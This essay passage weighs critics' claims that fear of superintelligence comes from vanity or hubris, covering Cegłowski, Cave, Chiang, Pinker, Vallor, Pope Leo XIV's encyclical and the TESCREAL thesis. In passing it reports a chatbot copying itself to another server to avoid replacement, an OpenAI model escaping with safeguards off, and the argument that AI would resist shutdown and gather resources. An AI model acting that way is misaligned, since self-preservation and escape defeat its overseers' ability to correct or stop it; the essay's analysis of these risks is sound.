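Sceptics who said that AI would soon stall have been wrong in recent years, but that does not seem to be a good reason to trust the long-term forecasts of people who expected more progress. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in its tournament by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so people who had forecast well were about as worried about humanity's future as people who had forecast badly.

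This is roughly what one should expect, because a forecaster can predict exam scores very well by extending a line on a chart, but no such line exists for what a machine cleverer than people would do. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents did things nobody had asked for, are better evidence of how such a machine would behave. They make it harder to insist that capable systems will simply do as they're told. They are much weaker evidence about whether such a system could defeat a determined human effort to stop it.

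Experts may also disagree for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show why. Understanding the argument may make people worry, as risk advocates can claim, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about safety, and those who find the subject silly stop reading early.

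The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answer will show which group better understood the speed of progress, but not whether Bostrom was right about what comes afterwards.

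## The charge that fear of superintelligence flatters those who hold it

Nobody can yet check what happens after machines surpass people, so many critics examine the people who make the predictions instead. They think fear of superintelligence survives partly because it flatters those who hold it. They argue that people who owe their jobs, money and reputation to being clever come to treat intelligence as the source of all power, so the worst threat they can imagine is a greater intelligence. On this view, only very clever people could understand or stop such a threat, which lets believers see themselves as the most important people alive.

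This explanation assumes that risk advocates are sincere, unlike the suspicion that companies warn of extinction to sell their products. It is also a causal claim, so finding a few conceited risk advocates would not confirm it, since conceited people hold many beliefs for good reasons.

### What the belief does to believers

Cegłowski devoted much of his 2016 talk, published by Idle Words, to what he called outside arguments. He gave the example of people in funny robes who knock on your door and tell you that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you question them about their evidence, and after an hour they may have convinced you. Taking the outside view means noticing that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concluding that they belong to a cult, however good their arguments are. Cegłowski thought people should also take the outside view of believers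 in superintelligence, because many of them are clever enough to out-argue anyone.

He then argued that one effect of sincere belief is grandiosity. Bostrom once imagined the happiness of each possible future life as a single teardrop of joy, and wrote that the tears could refill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion trillion lives is worth a thousand trillion lives in expectation, so no work on malaria or poverty can match that. Cegłowski said that people under communism had heard the same excuse for their hardships, that ordinary comfort had to wait until somebody had fixed the world.

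The warnings of September 2026 do not depend on such numbers. If Hubinger's 10% is right, the expected loss is about 800 million people alive today, which is alarming even without counting future lives. Cegłowski's objection works against people who multiply tiny probabilities by vast populations, but a critic of Hubinger has to dispute the 10% itself.

Cegłowski also saw megalomania in people who expect a superintelligence to take over the world, since they may decide that intelligent people should take over first and fix it. He complained that the industry was full of rich men who thought they were Batman. Some, he said, had begun to behave like the machine they feared, which he called "AI cosplay". His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who had assigned teams to reinvent cities and was working behind the scenes to swing an election. Cegłowski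 compared such people to children camping in the back garden who play with torches in their tent and mistake their own shadows for a monster.

In these examples the belief produces the self-importance, so they are not evidence for the usual charge that self-importance produces the belief. Cegłowski's version has held up fairly well. A decade later, Coxon was complaining about the race between AI companies, and The Spectator described "giant egos" in Silicon Valley who think that only they can control superintelligence and so must build it first. Someone can deplore that attitude and still fully believe in the danger, as Yudkowsky does.

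The outside view is a poor guide to whether the danger exists, because the result depends on which group the believers seem to resemble. Cegłowski compared them to a cult, but his opening story was about physicists who took a bizarre catastrophe seriously enough to calculate whether it could happen. Believers also look less like a cult than they did in 2016, because they now include OpenAI's chief scientist. Cegłowski's comparison with religion still circulates, for instance in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

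### Intelligence as a title to rule

The philosopher Stephen Cave (2017), in *Intelligence*, looked for the fear's roots in politics. Plato wanted philosophers to be kings, and his pupil Aristotle argued that some people are born to rule and others to be slaves, depending on how much reason they have. European colonisers later said that the peoples they conquered were not intelligent enough to govern themselves. Francis Galton, who pioneered the measurement of mental ability, also founded eugenics. In later decades, authorities in Europe and America forcibly sterilised people who had done badly in intelligence tests, 20,000 in California alone by Cave's count. Given this history, Cave was not surprised that people dread very intelligent robots.

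Cave (2020) gave a more careful version in *The Problem with Intelligence*. In 2017 he had written that Aristotle's line of thought had persisted for more than 2,000 years, but he now pointed out that for most of that time Europeans valued piety above cleverness and justified power by divine right or inheritance. Intelligence became important again from the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones and colonisers needed to justify conquest. During the First World War the US Army gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million recruits. The psychologist Carl Brigham used the results to rank races, an analysis he later admitted was baseless.

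Cave sees traces of this history in the way people talk about AI. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in a newspaper that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, with some 8,000 signatories, repeated the claim. Many people in the eighteenth century would have credited hard work and thrift. Hinton, too, seems to rank beings by intelligence. Spiked's *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (2023), which accuses him of overreaching, quotes him asking readers to imagine something as far above us in intelligence as we are above a frog. If a higher rank brings the right to rule, people who rank near the top among humans have reason to dread anything above them.

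These quotations show that some prominent risk advocates rate intelligence very highly, but not that this is why they are afraid. Cave calls the continuing influence of the history an assumption. One can also read the history as supporting the fear, because the peoples whom Europeans conquered were right to fear strangers who had better technology and thought they owed them nothing. Cave could answer that Europeans won those wars through guns, ships and institutions rather than intelligence. But that would return the argument to the difference between intelligence and power, where vanity is irrelevant.

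Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, focused more on how comfortable the believers were. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, published in The New York Times in 2016, she called the worry a distraction from software that already discriminates. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, she wrote that the people speaking loudest about superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom perhaps the biggest threat was "an artificially intelligent apex predator", while people who already face bias had more immediate things to fear.

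In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, M. F. Robbins (2026) revived the point twelve days after Coxon's posts, writing that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. He opens with King Æthelred of England, who responded to a Viking invasion in 1009 with three days of national fasting and prayer. By 1014 the king had fled to Normandy, and the Archbishop of York was preaching that the world was nearing its end. The world did not end, but the example is awkward for Robbins, since the Viking threat was real and Æthelred's mistake was to prepare for it so badly.

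### The feared machine as a self-portrait

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) began with Elon Musk's story of an AI that is asked to pick strawberries. It redesigns itself to do the job better until it destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought that most people find this absurd, but that technologists don't because they are familiar with similar behaviour in their own companies. He argued that they would love their start-ups to grow exponentially and destroy competitors without asking anyone's permission. He concluded that Silicon Valley had unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

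Chiang considered whether the warnings were a deliberate distraction and decided that they probably weren't. He reasoned that if they were, Mark Zuckerberg should have been giving the loudest ones, because Facebook had so much to distract people from, but Zuckerberg was fairly relaxed about AI. Critics rarely check a theory about motives against someone's behaviour in this way.

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that people who tell stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that natural selection gave some male primates a desire to dominate, but that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He found it telling that so few prophets imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to rule. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract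 from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compared the fear to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* similarly argues that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve.

Risk advocates agree with Pinker that intelligence and goals are separate. Their argument depends on this separation, because a machine whose goals don't follow from its intelligence has no built-in reason to care about people. They also don't think the machine would need a lust for power to avoid shutdown or gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. They call this pattern instrumental convergence. Commenters on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, complained under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker had argued about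 the subject for years without seeming to know this idea.

Pinker's latest essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), gives them a good example. It opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which a machine kills nearly everyone because people have become "too much of an impediment" to its factories and solar panels. The machine behaves like a property developer clearing a wood, and nothing in the passage suggests rivalry or a wish to be obeyed. This behavior is much closer to the self-portrait Chiang describes than to the one Pinker describes.

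The two theories undermine each other. Corporations have no hormones or primate ancestors, yet Chiang thinks they pursue growth without restraint. If he is right, seeking power doesn't require an evolved appetite for it, and Pinker's reassurance fails. Chiang's comparison also makes the danger easier to believe in, because it gives a familiar example of an organisation harming people it has no reason to hate.

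Pinker's second objection doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. He calls the story of the AI that turns everything into paper clips self-refuting, because it needs people brilliant enough to build an omnipotent machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot work out what its makers meant. Scott Alexander's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) responds to the point about the machine. Facebook's staff know that people value friendships away from screens, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A machine could likewise understand people perfectly and keep pursuing its own goal. The people able to build the system in the OpenAI incident did test it carelessly. As Ball reports, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the safeguards were off and that engineers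 had accidentally left the model a route to the internet.

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Chiang that anyone can find resemblances between a theory and the people who hold it. Star physicists absorb money that universities could spend on the arts, so a critic could say that they imagine collapsed stars swallowing everything nearby because they do the same, yet black holes exist. Some Hollywood celebrities who campaign about global warming behave terribly, but their behavior isn't evidence about carbon dioxide. He also argued that the worry didn't come from Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, and the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking took up the idea before the tycoons did.

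The history supports his objection, since Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, before anyone used the name Silicon Valley. Chiang could still be right about why the idea later appealed to billionaires. The objection also doesn't weaken Cave's version of the charge, because Good, Bostrom, Chalmers and Hawking all owed their reputations to their intellects.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) comes close to Pinker's view. It argues that we are scared of machines that want something, not machines that know a lot. In a July 2025 lecture it describes, Hinton told of a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers were about to replace it. The essay treats his account as a scary story. But the people responsible for the server would have to deal with the copy whether or not the chatbot had wanted anything.

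### "Superhuman" machines and special genius

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that talk of superhuman AI belittles people. At a conference in September 2023, she questioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns of losing control to it. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She shared his concern about putting unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence systems, and also wanted better governance. But she objected to the word "superhuman" because it suggests that solving problems is all there is to being human. That standard also ranks people who solve problems for a living above everyone else.

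People who warn about superintelligence could give up the word and keep their argument. They usually define it by performance on intellectual tasks, and a machine could outperform everyone on those while lacking everything Vallor values in people. A very capable machine without empathy or conscience would be more dangerous than one that had them. Psychologists could test her other claim, that such language leads people to think less of themselves.

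Ball is more concerned with deference. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect, he accused technology companies of cultivating a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions most people cannot understand. He thinks these men now believe the myth themselves, and that it underlies their warnings, which imply that AI is so dangerous because their "special genius" produced it. Interviewers assume that the makers must know best. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's estimate on *Newsnight*, the presenter said only, "Wow. Oh my god."

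Building a technology doesn't make someone an expert on its effects. Ball's earlier article cited Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded Google DeepMind, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so made drug developers despair. One would expect that kind of mistake from somebody who thinks intelligence is the only thing in short supply. But other things insiders say fit the myth of genius poorly. A person boasting of mastery would hardly admit, as Marks did, that developers can only nudge an AI towards good behaviour.

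### What a motive can prove

Even if the critics are right about every risk advocate's psychology, it does not follow that superintelligence is harmless. Concluding that it is would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief false because of how someone came to hold it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. A daydream is poor evidence about a molecule, but chemists tested the idea and found that benzene is a ring. Alexander gives an example from psychiatry, in which a patient says she thinks her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she unconsciously hates them herself, but the husband is in fact abusing them.

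Motives do matter when people ask others to take their word for something, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a company's unreleased models are very dangerous, and an employee who has seen them tells you that they are. If employees would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 30% of the time when it was false, the warning should raise your estimate to 25%. If self-importance led them to say so 80% of the time even when it was false, the warning should raise your estimate only to about 11%. A strong motive to warn can therefore make a warning useless as evidence, but the warning should lower your estimate below 10% only if employees are more likely to warn about safe models than about dangerous ones.

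The charge of self-regard counts most against claims that outsiders have to take on trust, such as a personal p(doom) or Coxon's report that senior staff sound more worried in private. It has little bearing on arguments that anyone can inspect or incidents that the companies have admitted. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident, and Ball complained that citing this took no inside knowledge. That is a fair reason not to treat Coxon as a special witness, but it also makes his motives largely irrelevant, because the incident happened regardless of them.

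One test of the charge is whether a proposed remedy would make the speaker more important. An executive who says the danger is so great that his own company must build superintelligence first does badly on this test. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, do better. They want an international treaty to stop all work that could produce superintelligence, and Soares told The Spectator that states should be prepared to bomb data centres as a last resort. The "anyone" in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes them. They still get the appealing role of prophet, but their proposal leaves no role for a brilliant engineer who saves the world.

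### Who is afraid

If pride in intelligence causes the fear, people whose status depends on intelligence should be more afraid than equally well-informed people whose status depends on something else. Reminding people of their own cleverness, or making them doubt it, should also change how dangerous they think AI is. Psychologists could run such experiments fairly cheaply. The existing data provide only indirect evidence, and they don't support the idea.

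In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. 12% expected that machines able to outperform people at almost all economically relevant tasks would have an extremely bad effect, possibly human extinction. Support for developing AI was higher among men (47%) than women (35%), and among people with programming experience (58%) than those without (31%). Support was also higher among richer and better-educated people. So the groups that Crawford described seem to have been more relaxed about AI than everyone else. This doesn't quite refute her, because she was writing about the loudest voices, and a person can support AI in general while fearing superintelligence.

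By September 2026 the fear was clearly not confined to an elite, since most respondents in the Blue Rose poll shared it to some degree. The critics can reply that a small group invented the idea because it flattered them, and that everyone else picked it up from the news.

Cegłowski subtitled his talk "The Idea That Eats Smart People", which suggests that being clever makes people vulnerable to the idea. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives this little support. Superforecasters have publicly proven their good judgement and have every reason to be proud of it, yet they were much less worried than the experts. Status also does not easily explain why the AI experts who knew least about safety in the 2025 survey were the least concerned, since they all had the status of AI experts.

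Many people outside the technology industry warn of the risk, but many of them, like Gowers and Bostrom, are academics who also make their living by thinking. Senator Sanders is a better counterexample to the idea that only clever men who build things believe in the danger. But his belief is not independent evidence, since he told *Newsnight*, as Ball recounts, that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves are saying this.

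### The vanity of being unsurpassable

Risk advocates can make a similar charge against their critics, who may refuse to believe that machines could surpass people because the thought wounds their pride. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, discussed this motive in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think.

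According to the theological objection, thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this limits a God who is supposed to be almighty, and who could surely give a soul to an elephant or a machine if he saw fit. He added that people who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children.

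Turing called another objection "heads in the sand". It holds that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. He noted that people seldom put it so openly, but thought the feeling affects most of those who consider the matter. People like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, he wrote, and would like it best if humanity were necessarily superior, because then it could never lose its commanding position. He suspected that the feeling was strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the objection too weak to need refuting and recommended consolation instead.

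The critics think that pride in intelligence makes clever people believe in superintelligence, whereas Turing thought it made them refuse to believe in thinking machines. Pride may have both effects, in different people, so we learn little about which way someone is likely to be wrong from knowing that they are proud of being clever.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky take Turing's side, and their view gives clever people little reason to feel superior. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that we put the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, though they are almost at the same point. To a mouse, both are unfathomably clever. Bostrom adds that we are probably the stupidest species capable of starting a technological civilisation.

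The charge of human vanity can be answered in the same way as the charge of self-regard, since a critic's wounded pride would not make superintelligence possible. It also does not apply to several of the critics. Cegłowski accepted that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and Vallor was writing about what makes people valuable, which is a separate question from whether machines can outperform them. Pinker wrote in 2015 that a machine could in principle "duplicate and exceed the powers of the human mind". He thought it unlikely in practice because nobody would have a strong enough economic reason to keep trying, but companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the attempt.

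## Pride, idolatry and the wish to surpass humanity

Many people who use the word hubris about superintelligence mean that building such a machine, or wanting to, is wrong because it goes beyond what human beings are permitted to do. They are not making a claim about anyone's psychology. This accusation is much older than computers, and religious writers still make it in roughly its original form. They mostly direct it at the people who build AI, as do many risk advocates.

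### Outrage, fire and a tower

In classical Athens, hubris was a crime, and any citizen could prosecute it. Aristotle defined it in the *Rhetoric* as shaming someone for pleasure, and said that people enjoy this because they think mistreating others makes them superior. Demosthenes wrote a speech for the victim of a beating, who told the jury that one attacker had stood over him, flapping his elbows and crowing like a fighting cock.

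Greek poets also wrote of hubris against the gods. In Aeschylus's *Persians*, King Xerxes ropes boats together so that his army can march across the strait between Asia and Europe, and then loses his fleet. His father's ghost says that he tried to master the gods, and that hubris has borne a harvest of ruin. Modern readers mostly know hubris in this sense, as overreach that brings its own punishment.

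Hubris in Athenian law required a victim, so the term fits the companies better than the people who warn about them. Coxon accused the companies of gambling with other people's lives, and an Athenian might have recognised the contempt in that. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may be badly overconfident, but doesn't degrade anyone by giving that estimate. Critics such as Gebru could answer that the warnings do have victims, because they draw attention away from people AI already hurts. That is the distraction claim, which depends on evidence about attention rather than on anyone's pride.

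Prometheus stole fire from the gods and gave it to people, and Zeus chained him to a rock as punishment. Mary Shelley gave *Frankenstein* the subtitle *The Modern Prometheus*, and critics of ambitious science still use the name. But an AI executive might welcome the comparison, because in *Prometheus Bound*, a play traditionally credited to Aeschylus, Zeus is the tyrant and Prometheus has also taught people numbers, writing and medicine.

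The Bible's best-known story of overreach is in the Book of Genesis. People who share one language settle on a plain and start to build a city with a tower meant to reach the heavens. God confuses their language so they cannot understand one another and scatters them across the earth.

### Babel and Jerusalem

Leo XIV (2026) made this tower the central image of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching, and this one opens with a choice between building a new Tower of Babel and building a city where God and humanity live together. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May, 135 years after Leo XIII signed an encyclical on industrial capitalism, and the Vatican published it ten days later.

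In Leo's reading, the builders of Babel were afraid of being scattered and wanted to make a name for themselves. They had a single language, technology and direction, and they planned their tower without reference to God. Leo contrasts them with Nehemiah, who returned to a ruined Jerusalem after the Babylonian exile and gave each family a section of the wall to rebuild. He later adds that if power grows while "the heart withers and human bonds fray", people will have built another Babel.

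Leo thinks that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, and he says that the real choice is between two paths of development, not between enthusiasm and fear. His "Babel syndrome" includes making an idol of profit, sacrificing the weak, and pretending that data can capture everything about a person, all of which a company could do without building a superintelligence.

Leo's view of intelligence is close to the one Cave and Vallor argue for on secular grounds. He writes that treating any one side of human life as absolute does damage, much as an ecosystem suffers when one species spreads at the expense of the rest. When people treat intelligence this way, it overshadows affection, the will, commitment and relationships. He also wants to discredit the assumption that technical power gives anyone a right to govern.

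Leo also criticizes transhumanism and radical posthumanism, which he considers part of the ideology of some centres of technological power. Transhumanists want to use medicine, devices and algorithms to enhance people. Radical posthumanists go further and look forward to a merger of people and machines, or to a stage of evolution at which humanity surpasses itself. His main objection is that once people think of the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they find it easier to accept that some lives are less useful or less worthy, and to justify "necessary sacrifices" by the most vulnerable.

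Leo also defends human limits. He accepts that people should try to relieve suffering, but writes that humanity often flourishes through its limitations, because people learn compassion through illness, loss and failure. He argues that removing all suffering would also remove love and desire. A transhumanist could reply that Leo gives no rule for distinguishing the limits people should accept from the diseases they should cure. People once regarded the deaths of many small children as part of the human condition, and few now want to return to that.

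Leo concludes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". The surrounding paragraphs suggest that he is rejecting the ambition to leave the human condition behind. He can't mean that no machine may outperform a person at anything, because he has already said that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computing capacity. He writes that Christians also hope to become "more than human", but through God's grace, and he contrasts that hope with "Promethean dreams" of greater self-sufficiency. He therefore disagrees with transhumanists partly about where transcendence comes from, which is not an empirical question.

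### What Leo leaves out

Leo does not discuss superintelligence or the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. The weapons he describes as capable of destroying all of humanity are nuclear. He rejects both "naïve enthusiasms" and "unfounded fears", but does not name the fears he considers unfounded. Neither the critics nor the risk advocates can fairly cite the encyclical to support their view of extinction.

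The Vatican had discussed the subject before. In January 2025 two of its departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis had commissioned, as the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro explains, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Magnifica Humanitas*. The note describes hopes and fears about superintelligence and treats existential risk as a danger that demands serious attention, although it raises this risk while discussing autonomous weapons.

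Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) calls Leo's language soft by comparison and complains that his encyclical sometimes reads like an AI ethics paper from 2022. A reader commenting below the article asks whether the head of an AI company would prefer an encyclical that lectures on data ownership and water use or one that demands independent testing before any frontier model is released. The comment reverses the distraction claim, since here the familiar present harms distract from a demand that companies would like even less.

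In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the risk advocate Olle Häggström looks for the reason in Leo's account of what AI is. Leo writes that these systems merely imitate some functions of human intelligence and do not understand what they produce. Häggström thinks this view easily leads to the assumption that machines can never challenge humanity's position. He sees the same view in Gebru and her co-author Emily Bender, but finds it more coherent in a pope, who believes in souls and so doesn't have to explain how a brain made only of atoms can think. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Pope's Love Letter to Humanity at the Dawn of AI*, the writer Yuval Levin also found Leo's definition of AI too narrow and dismissive.

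Häggström is guessing at Pope Leo's reasoning, but Leo's own description of AI gives little reassurance. He writes that these systems have no moral conscience, cannot judge good and evil and bear no responsibility for consequences. He adds that developers "cultivate" them more than they build them, and that even the designers understand them only to a limited extent. Most risk advocates would accept that description and consider it a reason for alarm.

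Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, pointed out a week after Coxon's posts that Leo had been talking about a pause long before them. In the encyclical, Leo defends "a slower pace in adopting AI" at times and asks for political involvement that can slow things down when everything is accelerating. Slower adoption is a milder demand than the ban on improving models that Coxon suggested, since a company could keep training stronger systems while hospitals and courts adopted them slowly.

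On 28 September, during a flight home from France, journalists asked Pope Leo whether he worried that AI could wipe out humanity. He asked himself whether he was in panic mode and answered, "No, I'm not. I sleep at night" (Mares, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears*). But he thought people should take the experts' concerns seriously and did not consider them "fake news", whereas President Trump had called the fear of rogue AI a hoax. Leo wanted political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations to meet and discuss what is already happening and what might come (Winfield, *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*). He also criticised technology executives who want no guardrails (The Straits Times, 2026, *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'*). Leo gave no probability, so his remarks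 lend authority to the concern without providing evidence for it.

### Real towers and false gods

Biblical scholars have questioned the encyclical's use of both its stories. In *What 'Magnifica Humanitas' misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I.*, an article for the Jesuit review America Magazine, Chopra-McGowan (2026) argues that Leo treats Babel as a story about people who forget where their power comes from. She writes that in Genesis the people do not merely imagine that they are powerful: "The danger is that they actually are." God says that nothing they propose will now be impossible for them, and scatters them to stop them from gathering too much power.

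A charge of hubris can mean that people are proud of a power they only imagine, in which case their project will fail and others can laugh at it. It can also mean that they have real power but no right to use it, in which case someone needs to stop them. Newport's view fits the first meaning, because he thinks the companies have no idea how to build the superintelligence they promise and will fail. Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to the second, because they fear the companies will succeed.

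Chopra-McGowan herself worries about power held by people. She argues that a world with one language is easier to monitor, manipulate and control, and that AI may similarly channel all information through the same few systems. Her reading therefore supports critics of big technology companies at least as much as people who fear rogue machines.

She also finds Nehemiah an awkward hero. He boasts of beating men who had married foreigners and pulling out their hair, and he builds a wall to separate those who belong in the city from those who don't. The theologian Matthew Shadle also calls the wall an ambivalent image in *Build the Wall!* (2026). The objection matters in practice because any plan to slow AI down also requires somebody to decide who may keep building it.

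Idolatry is a related accusation, but it concerns what people worship rather than their ambition. *Antiqua et Nova* says that putting something people have made in the place of God is idolatry, and that AI may tempt people more than older idols did, because a chatbot at least seems to speak, while the idols in the Psalms have mouths but cannot. It adds that AI is only a pale reflection of humanity, so people who worship it are worshipping themselves and becoming slaves to their own work.

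Sargeant (2026), in *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, adds that idolaters want too little as well as too much. She says the builders of Babel wanted to reach the sky without finding anyone there, and to make a god small enough to be safe. Her example is a woman with an AI boyfriend, who enjoys the conversation, never has to pick up his socks and can turn him off. This description fits AI companions, which people already buy, but it fits superintelligence less well, because the companies' own staff say they may be unable to turn it off.

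### Salvation by machine

Secular scholars have also found religious patterns in technology. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Christians in medieval Europe came to believe the useful arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. He traced this belief through Francis Bacon to the engineers who built nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. Noble thought that dreams of escaping the human condition had made such people careless of everyone else's needs.

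In his 2008 article *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world with popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He found that both sets of writers were unhappy with this world and the frail human body, and expected a new world where people would have better bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, those bodies would be machines running copies of human minds. Geraci was mainly explaining a hope, so his comparison supports criticism of people who long for superintelligence more than criticism of people who dread it.

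In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) extends the comparison to warnings of doom. Many religious stories of the end begin with a corrupt world and a prophecy. A time of trials follows, then a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a paradise. In the AI version, technologists rescue everyone by solving alignment. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses and concludes that the similarities make the warnings less relevant to policy and more interesting as signs of ancient anxieties.

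That conclusion doesn't follow, because the pattern fits real dangers as well as imaginary ones. Thelot's own example of a rescue in a secular story is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids are a real danger, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of one by crashing a spacecraft into it. The list of failed predictions is also weak evidence, since nobody would be alive to record a correct one.

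Thelot also makes the pattern fit risk advocates only by combining the fears of people who want to stop superintelligence with the hopes of people who want to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a catastrophe would kill everyone, not lead to paradise. The essay is better on who would get into the paradise. Thelot argues that the leading visionaries are mostly rich Western men, and that uploading minds or leaving the planet would save only those who could afford it.

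### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a historical case for a link between the hopes and the fears. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of seven overlapping movements, whose initials form the acronym:

- Transhumanism is the wish to use technology to overcome human limits.
- Extropianism was a largely Californian movement, strongest in the 1990s, that wanted endless growth and self-transformation.
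- Singularitarianism is the belief that an intelligence explosion is coming and that people should try to steer it.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space.
- Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on how to think clearly.
- Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.
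- Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres trace these movements back to eugenics. An important link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who led the British Eugenics Society and popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. They think the aim of breeding better people has become the aim of creating superior beings, and that the habit of ranking lives has persisted. On their account, people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction belong to the same tradition, whose members claim to benefit everyone while their projects harm marginalised groups. They want engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything.

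There is good evidence that the movements overlap. Bostrom helped found a transhumanist association in 1998, and Yudkowsky took part in extropian discussions as a teenager. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in artificial general intelligence and with helping DeepMind get funding.

Some prominent people in AI have also made statements that fit Gebru and Torres's account. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay by Yudkowsky and Soares on the website for their book, quotes the AI pioneer Richard Sutton asking whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, and calling it "kind of arrogant" to think that our form should last forever. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

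But the acronym groups people who disagree about the most important question. Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop work on superintelligence, while Altman runs a company that is trying to build it. Many effective altruists give money to malaria charities and have no interest in uploading their minds. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto for faster technological progress listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemy ideas. That year James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected that Torres's use of the acronym resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored socialists and feminists who had also hoped to transform humanity.

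The argument from ancestry is even weaker, because it commits the genetic fallacy. Huxley's support for eugenics has no bearing on whether people can control a machine more capable than they are. The thesis also does not fit many people who warn about the risk, since Hinton, Bengio and Gowers did not come to their worries through extropianism. It best explains why some wealthy people want superintelligence so much.

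### The same charge from risk advocates

In their essay, Yudkowsky and Soares accuse AI companies of something very like hubris, though they do not use the word. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%, yet he continued to build AI. Even his lower figure is 10,000 times the engineers' limit, and the disaster could be vastly worse.

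One objection is that engineers calculate their number, whereas Amodei's is a guess. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this and reply that it makes matters worse. That seems right as a point about engineering. Nobody would let a firm open a bridge because its chief engineer felt it would probably stand. Amodei's guess might be far too high, but if so, his company should be able to show why.

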